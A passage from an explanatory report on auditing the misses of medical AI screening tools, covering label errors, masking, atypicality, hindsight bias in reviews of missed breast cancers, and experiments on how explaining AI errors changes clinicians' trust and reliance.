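| Rare presentation | The sign is clear, but the software learned from few cases like this one | Experts recognise the disease, and the training data contain few similar cases | Add such cases to the training data |
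| Masking | Another condition hides or distorts the sign | The other condition is more common in missed cases than in detected ones | Stop relying on negative results in patients with that condition |
| Wrong label | The patient did not have the disease | A better test or a second expert finds no disease | Correct the record |

Staff should check the label first, because the other three reasons assume that the patient was ill. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) describes software that picks out pathology reports containing findings that have to be reported, mostly cancers. In a test on 418,516 reports, it appeared to miss 478 of these. The researchers read 30 of the 478 at random and could find nothing reportable in 26. The other four described rare reportable findings. If the sample is representative, more than 400 of the 478 apparent misses were labelling errors,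 and the typical true miss was a rare presentation.

Labelling errors accounted for a smaller share of the misses in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Acute Heart Failure* (2025), where software looked for heart failure on chest CT scans and the labels came from radiology reports. A radiologist reviewed 61 of the software's 62 misses and judged that 24 of the patients did not have acute heart failure. The review covered only cases where the software disagreed with the label, and not patients whose heart failure both had missed, so it could only improve the software's measured accuracy.

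Cases where the software disagrees most strongly with the label may be difficult rather than mislabelled. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) warns that the two look alike on common measures of this kind, so a clean-up based on those measures would also discard difficult cases. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) treats mislabelled, outlying and atypical cases as separate problems, and notes that methods for finding "hard" cases target different types and often lack quantitative tests. Any of the four reasons would lead one to expect a low score for a missed patient, so staff need evidence from outside the software to choose between them.

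### Measuring how unusual a case is

Rarity is the easiest of the four to measure. The lists of numbers used to retrieve similar training images can also show how far the missed patient is from the training cases. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) defines two common measures of this distance and tests such measures on images of skin lesions.

The Mahalanobis distance compares the patient with the average case in each class and keeps the smallest result. If *z* is the patient's list, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class *c*, and Σ describes how the numbers vary and move together, then

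$$D^2(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The Σ term makes unusual combinations of measurements count for more. Suppose temperature and pulse usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. One patient is two standard deviations above average on both. Another is two above on temperature and two below on pulse. Both are a straight-line distance of 2.8 standard deviations from the average patient, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because a high temperature is much rarer with a slow pulse than with a fast one.

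The nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the patient is from the closest training case, or from the *k*th closest, rather than from an average. A patient can be far from every average and still have a close neighbour. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), which applies both kinds of measure to heart ultrasound, recommends the distance to the single closest case for checking whether the training data contain at least one similar image.

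To interpret either distance, staff would have to compare it with the distances of patients whose disease the software detected, and they would need the supplier's training data. A hospital could use its own past patients instead, but the distances would then show how unusual a patient is for that hospital, not necessarily for the software's training data.

A large distance from the training data is evidence of a rare presentation. A small distance is consistent with all the other reasons for a miss, because a patient with a faint sign resembles the many healthy people in the data. That patient is atypical of people with the disease but typical of the people screened. A masked case may also be close to the many patients who have only the masking condition. Calling a patient atypical therefore requires a comparison group, much as an attribution does.

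Research on whether distance predicts errors is mixed. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) found that predictions for atypical inputs and rare classes were less accurate, and that predictions for atypical inputs were more overconfident than others made with similar confidence. In health-care language models, *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024) found no clear relation between atypicality and how well confidence matched accuracy, but accounting for atypicality helped predict failures in most experiments. *Decodable but Not Accessible* reports that distance-based scores failed as a guide to reliability on skin lesions. A large distance is a reason to look for similar cases in the training data, but it doesn't show that rarity caused the miss.

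### The Wolff-Parkinson-White study

Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, tested several explanations of the same set of misses against independent evidence, which few studies do. The study is small, its single author did all the modelling on a laptop, and no cardiologist read the recordings, so it is useful here mostly for its method.

People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome (WPW) are born with an extra electrical pathway in the heart, which raises the risk of sudden death in some of them. The pathway activates part of the ventricles early. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), the activation of the ventricles produces a spike called the QRS complex. Early activation can slur the start of this spike, which is called a delta wave, and also widens the complex. A textbook sign is a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds (ms).

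Altman combined a German and a Chinese collection of ECGs, in which 142 of 66,951 recordings had a WPW label. The error analysis covers 115 of these, each scored by models that had not trained on it. The software detected 80 and missed 35. Only the German collection had usable records of other heart conditions and showed whether a person had confirmed each label. It contained 14 of the misses and 43 of the detected cases, so most of the analysis leaves out the other 21 misses.

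#### A faint sign, and a tool that reversed it

If the missed cases had a fainter sign, their QRS complexes should be narrower. Altman had three measurements of QRS width for the same 57 recordings, from the ECG machine, a program written for the analysis, and a widely used open-source tool.

| Measured by | Median QRS width, detected | Median QRS width, missed |
|---|---|---|
| ECG machine | 140.0 ms | 103.0 ms |
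| Program written for the study | 118.0 ms | 76.5 ms |
| Open-source tool | 96.0 ms | 136.5 ms |

The missed cases had narrower widths than the detected ones in both the machine's measurements and the purpose-built program's, although the program was crude and gave nine of the 57 recordings a physiologically impossible width below 60 ms. The open-source tool measured much greater widths in the missed cases than in the detected ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the tool's widths had a correlation of −0.22 with the machine's.

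By the machine's measurements, the software was more likely to miss WPW when the QRS complex was narrow. An auditor who had only the open-source tool could have made a convincing case for the opposite. Some heart conditions, such as bundle-branch block, widen the QRS complex and could hide a delta wave, and several of the missed patients did have a condition that deforms the complex. Seeing wide complexes in patients with known heart disease, the auditor might have blamed masking and advised clinicians to distrust the software when the QRS is wide.

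The mistake is hard to notice because the disease interferes with the measurement. A delta wave blurs the point where the QRS complex starts, and programs that look for that point fail several times more often on such beats than on normal ones. Altman concludes more generally that when a disease degrades the instrument used to study the errors, the analysis can be consistent, plausible and "wrong in sign". The German collection happened to include the machine's own measurements, without which any finding about QRS width would have been only a hypothesis.

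#### Masking, and the cost of asking twelve questions

Before testing for masking, Altman listed the conditions that would count as masking, including bundle-branch block, enlarged ventricles and a past heart attack. Five of the 14 missed patients had at least one, compared with two of the 43 detected patients. If masking made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0073).

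But this was one of twelve tests on the same errors. With twelve independent tests and no real differences, the chance that at least one p-value falls below the usual cut-off of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Altman used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, the third by 10, and so on. Masking had the third smallest, so its corrected value is 0.073, above the cut-off. Only the machine's QRS width stayed below the cut-off after correction, at 0.000027.

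The result would have survived if one more of the 14 missed patients had had such a condition, so it shouldn't be read as evidence against masking. Altman also cites a Chinese screening programme in which software reading a simpler, single-lead ECG detected 48% of WPW cases in people with no other heart condition and 20% in people with one, though the numbers there were small too. Masking is the leading candidate after faintness, and a hospital could reasonably take more care with these patients while it collects more cases.

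#### Uncertain labels and rare examples

Of the 57 recordings labelled WPW in this group, 44 had a label that no person had confirmed. The software missed 9 of those 44 (20%) and 5 of the 13 with confirmed labels (38%). The difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if labelling errors caused many of the 14 misses.

The reason for a single miss can remain unclear. Altman also ran the software on a third collection with only two WPW recordings. One scored in the lowest band and had a narrow QRS and no visible delta wave. Either the label was wrong or the sign was extremely faint. Only a cardiologist could decide which, so the study counts the recording as a miss.

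The study has indirect evidence about rarity, though it did not measure how far the missed cases were from the training data. Altman retrained the software's stronger component on between 12 and 115 WPW cases. The component's average precision, which measures how well it ranks true cases above others, rose from 0.317 to 0.715 and was still rising at 115 cases. More examples would therefore probably reduce the misses, but this doesn't show which of the 35 patients they would help detect.

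A miss can also have two possible reasons. Altman sorts the 14 misses into nine with an unconfirmed label, three with a confirmed label and a masking condition, and two with neither problem. Since five patients had a masking condition, two of the nine with an unconfirmed label must have had one too. Checking for masking first would give five with a masking condition, seven with only an unconfirmed label, and two with neither. As with the four-cause census of brain tumours, the order of the checks affects the totals, so staff should report the overlap.

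### What reviews of missed breast cancers found

Mammography has the largest literature on what AI misses, but few studies describe the missed cancers in any detail. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found seven suitable studies, covering 447,676 examinations. Only three described the cancers the software missed. They had 7, 13 and 212 misses, and each used a different threshold.

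A small set of misses can easily mislead an auditor. Six of the seven in the 2021 study by Lång and colleagues were spiculated masses, which have spiky edges, in women with dense breasts, but this doesn't establish that the software has trouble with spiculated masses. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 cancers to which two other AI models had given very high scores. A spiculated mass was the most common feature, at 29%, and none of the 120 healthy women with similarly high scores had one. For those models, at least, a spiculated mass seems to be among the clearer signs of cancer. To tell whether the 2021 software was different, an auditor would need to know how many of the 61 cancers it detected were also spiculated. Zeng and colleagues give the tissue types of those 61 but not their appearance.

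The 2022 study by Larsen and colleagues, with 212 misses, allows a better comparison. Invasive cancers made up similar shares of the missed and detected cancers, at 88% and 84%. Interval cancers, however, made up 53% of the misses and only 12% of the detected cancers. The missed tumours were also somewhat smaller.

#### Size

The most consistent finding is that missed cancers tend to be small. Hall (2025), in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*, reports that commercial software missed 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers in a Korean study by Woo and colleagues. Of the missed cancers, 82% were no larger than 2 cm, compared with 61% of the detected ones. Women with missed cancers were also younger, averaging 49.7 years compared with 55.1, and fewer had cancer in their lymph nodes.

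The software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which usually respond to hormones, but only 9% of HER2-enriched cancers. Woo and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the specks of calcium that often accompany HER2-enriched tumours. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the software missed, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*

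This fits the idea of a faint sign, which the Bergen review of interval cancers also supports. In that review, Moshina and colleagues found nothing that warranted a recall in 12 of the 19 cancers with low AI scores.

#### Density

Breast density is a popular explanation for missed cancers because dense tissue can hide a tumour, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. RSNA writes that the software in the Korean study was more likely to miss cancers in dense tissue, and Hall reports that 59% of the misses radiologists judged actionable were in dense tissue. But more than 70% of the women in the study had dense breasts, so the 59% can't show that density made a miss more likely. As Hall quotes it, Woo and colleagues' list of features associated with missed cancers does not include density.

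In *Strengths and challenges of the artificial intelligence* (Mansour, Soliman and colleagues, 2022), the AI missed 254 of 2,169 cancers, but every woman in the study had dense breasts, so there was no comparison group without them.

Human misses don't always follow the expected pattern either. *Cancers not detected in one-view breast tomosynthesis screening* describes a Swedish trial in which 36% of the cancers that readers overlooked were in dense breasts, compared with 61% of those they detected. This may be partly because dense tissue hides some tumours so well that reviewers do not count them as overlooked. Including the cancers that were invisible on review raises the share of missed cancers in dense breasts to 53%, which is still below the 61% for detected cancers.

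#### Cancers missed by AI and by people

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, compared 15 cancers that AI had missed with 11 that human readers had missed. Fourteen radiologists described each one without knowing who had missed it. The median size was 9 mm for the AI's misses and 21 mm for the humans'. Readers saw no lesion in 29% of their assessments of the AI's misses and 16% of their assessments of the human ones. The researchers suggest that people more often overlooked a visible lesion, whereas the AI more often scored a lesion too low.

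There are two reasons for caution. The 14 radiologists agreed poorly on most features, including how visible the lesions were. Also, 10 of the 11 human misses came from one hospital, in Padua, which contributed only two of the AI's misses, so the difference in size could partly be a difference between Padua and the other hospitals.

Other studies agree about which cancers AI misses but not about which ones humans miss. RSNA (2025) describes a study of cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. The ones the AI marked tended to be larger and were more likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, however, human readers dismissed 13 cancers that AI had correctly flagged, with a median size of only 11 mm. Dismissing a flagged lesion is a different mistake from never noticing one, and *Radiological review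 of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* calls the first misinterpretation and the second misperception. The 26 cases do not support a summary as broad as "AI misses small cancers and people miss large ones".

### Hindsight bias

Another weakness of most of these reviews is that the reviewers knew there was a cancer to find. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once you know it happened. A reviewer who knows where a tumour appeared will look at that spot on the earlier mammogram, see a slight shadow, and find it hard to believe that anyone could have missed it.

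*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) measured how much the review method changes the share of cancers classed as missed. Six Norwegian radiologists reviewed the same earlier mammograms of 231 interval cancers under different conditions. When each read alone, with the cancers mixed among other mammograms and the outcomes hidden, 46 of the cancers (19.9%) counted as missed. When they knew the outcomes, 83 (35.9%) did. Under the strictest rule, which required a rating of at least "probably malignant", three (1.3%) did.

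Radiologists may also class more cancers as missed when they know they are taking part in a review. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, inserted 21 interval cancers into radiologists' daily work, no more than one a day, with the identifying details changed. The radiologists classed three as missed. In an ordinary review, where the cancers were also mixed with normal mammograms but readers knew the exercise was not routine work, they had classed six as missed. With 21 cancers, the difference could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction.

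Hindsight tends to make faint signs look obvious to an auditor, who then concludes that the AI failed on an easy case and trusts it less than she should. Radiologists judged 62% of the misses in the Korean study to be actionable, but every woman in that study had cancer, so the true share may well be lower. Findings that a cancer wasn't visible are more reliable, because hindsight only makes signs look clearer. It can't explain why reviewers saw nothing for the 12 low-scoring cancers in Bergen, even when they knew where to look.

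A related problem, outcome bias, is judging a decision by how things turned out. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors graded diagnostic decisions in written cases that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. *Investigators are human too* found that people who investigate patient-safety incidents assigned more responsibility to staff when the harm was more severe. They rated incidents of every severity as fairly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, which the researchers think may be hindsight bias. Both studies are about judging people, and the effect on judgements of software may differ in size, but an auditor who reads about a miss that led to a death should expect some of the same bias.

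Most reviews can hide the outcome at first. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists read the interval cancers mixed with 90 normal mammograms, without knowing where any tumour was. Reviewers in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* looked at the screening image before the later diagnostic one. Somebody eventually has to know where the tumour was to say whether the software's mark was on it. The Norwegian study recommends reviewing cases both with and without knowledge of the outcome.

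### A procedure for reading explanations of misses

These studies suggest a way for monitoring staff to read a batch of explanations without talking themselves into a pattern:

1. Before opening any explanation, write down what it would show under each of the four reasons. Altman did this for a heatmap of detected WPW cases. Colour at the start of the QRS complex would suggest that the network was using the delta wave, while colour at the edges of the recording would suggest a technical fault. The map was brightest on the QRS complex, including its start. Even so, the QRS complex is the most prominent part of any ECG, and a network trained to find some other disease might well have produced the same map. The criteria should therefore include a control that could prove the favoured reading wrong.
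2. Collect detected cases from the same source as the misses. When Altman pooled the two collections, the missed patients seemed to have a different heart rate from the detected ones (p = 0.019 before correction). But 60% of the misses came from the Chinese collection, where heart rates were different anyway, and the effect disappeared within the German one.
3. Ask a colleague to mix the misses with detected cases and healthy people, and to remove the outcomes and the software's scores. Reviewers record what they see and how sure they are before they get the outcome or the explanation, since a heatmap can give away where to look.
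4. Check the suspected cause with a measurement that depends neither on the software nor on anything the disease distorts. If no such measurement exists, call the finding a hypothesis.
5. List every comparison, including the ones that found nothing, and correct for the total.

Ten misses can be enough if the pattern is strong. Suppose the reviewer in the invented programme compares her ten missed patients with the 40 detected ones on twelve features. She finds from pharmacy records that eight of the ten take the drug that hides a key symptom, but only two of the 40 do. The p-value is about 0.0000035, or 0.00004 after multiplying by twelve to correct for the number of features tested. If four of the ten and four of the 40 had taken the drug, the p-value would have been 0.04, which looks significant, but the correction would have raised it to 0.49. She should then keep the drug on her list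 of possible explanations and write down the criteria before testing it on the next misses.

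## What happens to trust when staff are told why the system erred

Once the reviewer has a likely cause for the misses, she has to explain it to the people who run the system and use its results. Researchers in several fields have found that people trust a system less after seeing it make mistakes, and that giving them a reason for the mistakes can restore some of that trust. Restoring trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, which is harder to test.

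### The camouflaged soldiers

The best-known evidence comes from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which describes three experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and said whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. A program helped by giving its own answer.

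At first the students considered the program trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the program more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the same research group's earlier use of the task. Each student saw about 200 photographs for three-quarters of a second each, and about half of the photographs contained a soldier. The researchers told students that the program scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. It then displayed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. An "absent" for a photograph that contained a soldier is equivalent to a missed case.

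In those earlier experiments, the students' mistakes depended on when they saw the program's answer. Students who saw it before deciding had an error rate of 0.27 on photographs the program got wrong and 0.13 on those it got right, so over-reliance was the bigger problem. Other students saw the program's answer only after deciding. At the end, they had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who had just learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own decisions.

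An audit is more like the second arrangement, because the auditor reviews the output afterwards instead of using it to reach a diagnosis. If the comparison holds, an auditor who sees a run of misses may well trust the system too little, and explaining the misses could help.

In the 2003 experiments, however, students learned why the program might err in general, not why it had erred on a particular photograph. They could in principle have worked out from this which answers to doubt. If a program looks for contrast, for example, its "absent" answers are least reliable where a soldier would blend into the background. But the students' trust rose even where it was unwarranted, so knowing why the program might err did not protect them from over-relying on it.

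### Repair or excuse

These results could mean that the explanation repairs unjustified distrust. On this reading, students who have watched a good program fail a few times trust it too little, and learning why it failed corrects this. The results could also mean that people forgive an error once they understand it, and then accept the next one too.

The 2003 experiments include both repairs and excuses. An explanation that raises trust in accurate and inaccurate programs alike will look like a repair when the program is more accurate than the student and an excuse when it is less accurate. Suppose a student working alone judges 75% of the photographs correctly. If the explanation persuades her to follow a program that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. If the program is right 60% of the time, following it lowers her accuracy by 15 points.

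A good explanation can justify more trust. In the invented programme, eight of the ten misses were among the 500 people on the symptom-hiding drug. A reviewer who learns this has good reason to trust the other 8,465 results more than before. If she hears only that the missed patients were atypical, she does not know which results to doubt and has no good reason to trust any of them more.

Suppose the next round of screening produces the same numbers. A reviewer who has heard about the earlier misses, but not their cause, loses confidence in the system and retests 3,500 unflagged people at random. A reviewer who has also heard the cause has much more confidence in it and retests only 500. She might choose the 500 people who take the drug, or, if the explanation simply reassured her, she might choose 500 people at random.

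| What the reviewer knows and does | Results she accepts | Misses among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of the misses, retests 3,500 at random | 5,465 | 6 |
| Knows the cause, retests the 500 who take the drug | 8,465 | 2 |
| Knows the cause, retests 500 at random | 8,465 | 9 |

Both readings predict that trust will rise. The reviewers in the last two rows could give identical answers to a questionnaire about trust, and they accept the same number of results. They differ only in the third column. To fill it in, an experimenter has to know which later results were right and which were wrong, and record what the reviewer did about each kind. The merely reassured reviewer also accepts more misses than the one who never got an explanation.

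### Later experiments with explained errors

In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) also found a rise in trust, this time with chatbots. Their conversational agents misunderstood people, or failed to understand them at all, and then tried to repair the error. Trust was higher after an apology, an explanation of the error or a set of counterfactual options than after no repair, but asking the user questions did not help. Overall, the human-like and explanation-based repairs did not differ significantly. TU Dortmund reports that the study had 261 participants and that those who got explanation-based repairs were more likely to continue using the agent.

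An apology contains no information about when the agent will fail next. If it restores trust about as well as an explanation does, at least part of the explanation's effect probably has little to do with what people learn from it. That favours the excuse reading, although apologies and explanations could raise trust by the same amount for different reasons. The extra use benefits whoever runs the chatbot, but it helps users only if the agent's later answers are useful.

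Explanations seem to restore less trust as mistakes accumulate. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley-Michigan, 2023) reports an experiment that compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises. After a robot had made three mistakes, none of these fully restored people's trust. This could be reasonable, since three mistakes are stronger evidence of a bad robot than one, even if each is well explained. A screening service that sends its staff a separate explanation for every miss should expect later ones to reassure them less.

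The wording of an explanation may also affect trust. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 participants, found that people thought AI agents more intelligent and likeable if the agents accepted the blame for an error and apologised sincerely than if they blamed others. Telling staff that the patient was atypical comes close to blaming the patient, so it might restore less trust than admitting that the supplier trained the software on too few such cases, even if both explanations describe the same miss. This is a guess, because nobody in the study was judging medical software.

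#### An experiment in which trust fell

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a task closer to an auditor's and found the opposite result. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's answer, with LIME highlighting the ten most influential words, and made a final decision.

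Some participants also completed a training exercise on eight reviews. The AI was right about four and wrong about the other four, and only half of the explanations were useful for finding the correct answer. Participants corrected the highlights they thought were misleading and said whether the AI was right. After each review, they learned whether the AI was right and which highlights they had failed to correct. He et al. hoped this would teach people that both the advice and the explanations could be wrong, and help them judge each new answer on its merits.

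In a study by He and colleagues, participants relied on the AI less after the training, and their reliance did not become more appropriate. They also underestimated how well the AI performed. The researchers suggest that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses may be responsible.

The mix of training examples may also have misled participants, who saw the AI do no better than chance and may have assumed this was its usual accuracy. An auditor who reads only misses sees an even more skewed sample, in which the system is always wrong.

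### When nobody points out the error

In all of these experiments, people could see that the system had made a mistake, but hospital staff often have to infer mistakes from what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether physicians can do this. The participants, 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other, were recruited online and said they worked as doctors.

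Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on everyone. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

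| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

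The doctors followed the labels in both experiments and ended up believing them. Their ratings hardly differed between the two, even though the drug worked in the first and did nothing in the second.

Following the labels also made the labels look right. In the first experiment, a doctor who gave the drug at the average rates would see about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover, but only 14 of the other 30, because she had treated fewer of them. To discover that the labels were wrong, she would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates among only the patients she had treated. A screening service has a similar problem when it tests only the people its software flags.

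The experiments were artificial. They gave the doctors no medical history, and Vinas and colleagues think the doctors probably assumed somebody had already validated the AI. The experiments also included no explanation of the AI's errors, so the results can't show what effect one would have had. But they do suggest that some staff who read an explanation of a miss will never have lost trust in the system. An explanation that raises their trust may push it too high.

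Even obvious failures do not always change what people do. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. One part of the plant failed periodically. The operators could switch each part between automatic and manual control at any time, but they rarely did so within a session, even after a failure.

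### An explanatory note for patients

Explanations of disagreements can also affect trust in the people who work with the AI. In a 2026 study in *European Radiology*, Pesapane and colleagues surveyed 600 women having routine mammograms at two centres in Milan. Each woman read one of four hypothetical reports, chosen at random. The first gave only the radiologist's reading. The second added that the AI's result matched that reading, the third that it differed, and the fourth that it differed, with a note explaining the result.

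EMJ's summary, *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*, reports that when the AI disagreed with the radiologist and there was no note, trust in the radiologist fell from 90.1 to 73.0 on a 100-point scale. The share of women who felt anxious rose from 16% to 58%, the share who would want a second opinion from 8.7% to 50%, and the share who would consider legal action from 38.7% to 60.7%. With the note, trust was largely intact, 25.3% felt anxious, and fewer women would seek a second opinion or consider suing. More than 85% of women in every group approved of using AI, so the disagreement seems to have damaged the radiologist's standing more than the AI's.

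In the single-centre survey *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 201 of 222 patients felt that physicians who disagree with an AI should explain why.

The Milan survey does not show whether the note improved the women's judgement. It measured what they would feel and intend, which fits the repair reading and the excuse reading equally well. The women had no way of knowing whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Most of the AI's flags in screening are false alarms, so a note that defends the radiologist will usually reassure women who do not have cancer. But in one of the breast-screening studies described earlier, human readers dismissed 13 cancers that AI had correctly flagged. A well-written note would have reassured those women too, when a second opinion might have saved them a delay.

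### Explaining only when trust is low

If explanations raise trust, it makes sense to save them for people who trust the system too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from lists of symptoms. They explained the AI's current advice rather than a past error, but they measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately, which is necessary for telling whether explanations repair trust or excuse errors.

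Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated, and the version the doctors used was right 71% of the time.

Trust affected whether the doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. When they had initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

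The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, write a short explanation supporting each possible answer, including the wrong ones. One group never saw these explanations, a second always saw them, and a third saw them only when their trust was 4 or lower. Each group had 20 doctors and, for each version of the science task, 30 laypeople.

In moments of low trust, under-reliance was 13–31% lower in the third group than in the first across the tasks, and the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance was 9–38% lower. Any increase in over-reliance must therefore have been smaller than the drop in under-reliance, which is evidence of trust repair. Final decisions were also 10–19% more accurate. Showing the explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

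When trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason tested a counter-explanation that gave one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy. Using supporting explanations when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high worked better than using either kind alone.

Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Participants who got a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In a separate experiment on the science questions, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was thinking for 10 seconds before its advice did not help. That makes delay a less likely reason for the drop in under-reliance, but participants could not use those 10 seconds to consider the advice because they had not yet seen it.

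A hospital would find this hard to copy. Participants learned the correct answer within moments and reported their trust after every problem, whereas a screening service may wait years to learn of a miss. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour alone, but their estimates were not accurate enough to show when it was low or high. Even when a reviewer's trust is known to be low, she may be right. If she rates her trust in the system at 3 out of 10 for patients on the symptom-hiding drug, a supporting explanation could raise her trust when it should stay low.

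### Monitoring staff

None of these experiments explained real missed cases to monitoring staff and then recorded which later results the staff trusted. The students looking for soldiers learned why a program might err, and trusted it more. The people judging hotel reviews examined individual errors and their explanations, and relied on the AI less. A safety lead who reads a file of explained misses learns the reasons for errors, like the students, but also sees a sample full of errors, like the people judging hotel reviews. Her trust could rise or fall, and the change alone would not show whether she had learned which patients to call back.

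## Image explanations shown beside right and wrong advice

Unlike the safety lead reviewing her file of explained misses, a clinician who gets live advice doesn't know which advice is wrong. To test whether explanations help clinicians, researchers have given doctors medical images with a mix of right and wrong advice, and have also shown some of the doctors a heatmap or a marked region.

Explanations of live advice, like explanations of past misses, could improve clinicians' judgement or just make them trust the system more. Suppose that without explanations, clinicians accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. If explanations expose errors, clinicians might still accept 80% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice. If explanations merely reassure them, the figures might rise to 90% and 65%. An experimenter who tested only right advice would see no benefit in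 the first case and a clear benefit in the second.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that annotations on the X-rays made physicians without radiology training more accurate, but the analysis covered only correct advice. This limits what we can learn about whether explanations help physicians judge advice or just make them more likely to follow it. To separate these effects, an experiment needs both correct and incorrect advice, and a comparison group that gets the advice without an explanation.

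### Biased advice in 13 US states

In one experiment between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. They judged two patients without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. For six more patients, they also saw an AI's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a systematically biased model for the other three. A random half of the clinicians saw image-based explanations with the predictions.

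| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have made accuracy slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the favourable end of that range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without any AI.

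The researchers concluded that commonly used explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is fair as long as nobody reads it as proof that explanations have no effect. The results don't suggest that explanations made people accept more bad advice either, since accuracy was slightly higher with them under both models. (A biased model can still be right about some of the three diagnoses, and a standard one can be wrong, so this is not quite a comparison of wrong advice with right.)

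### Boxes and example images

Another experiment, also in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with an assistant called ChestAId. The researchers told them that it performed about as well as experts, but it was a simulation. Radiologists had prepared a right and a wrong suggestion for every X-ray, and each physician got six right and two wrong, assigned at random. The same X-rays came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so harder X-rays can't explain the difference in results between right and wrong advice.

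One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw an example X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Three radiologists had made these explanations by hand.

| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
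| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

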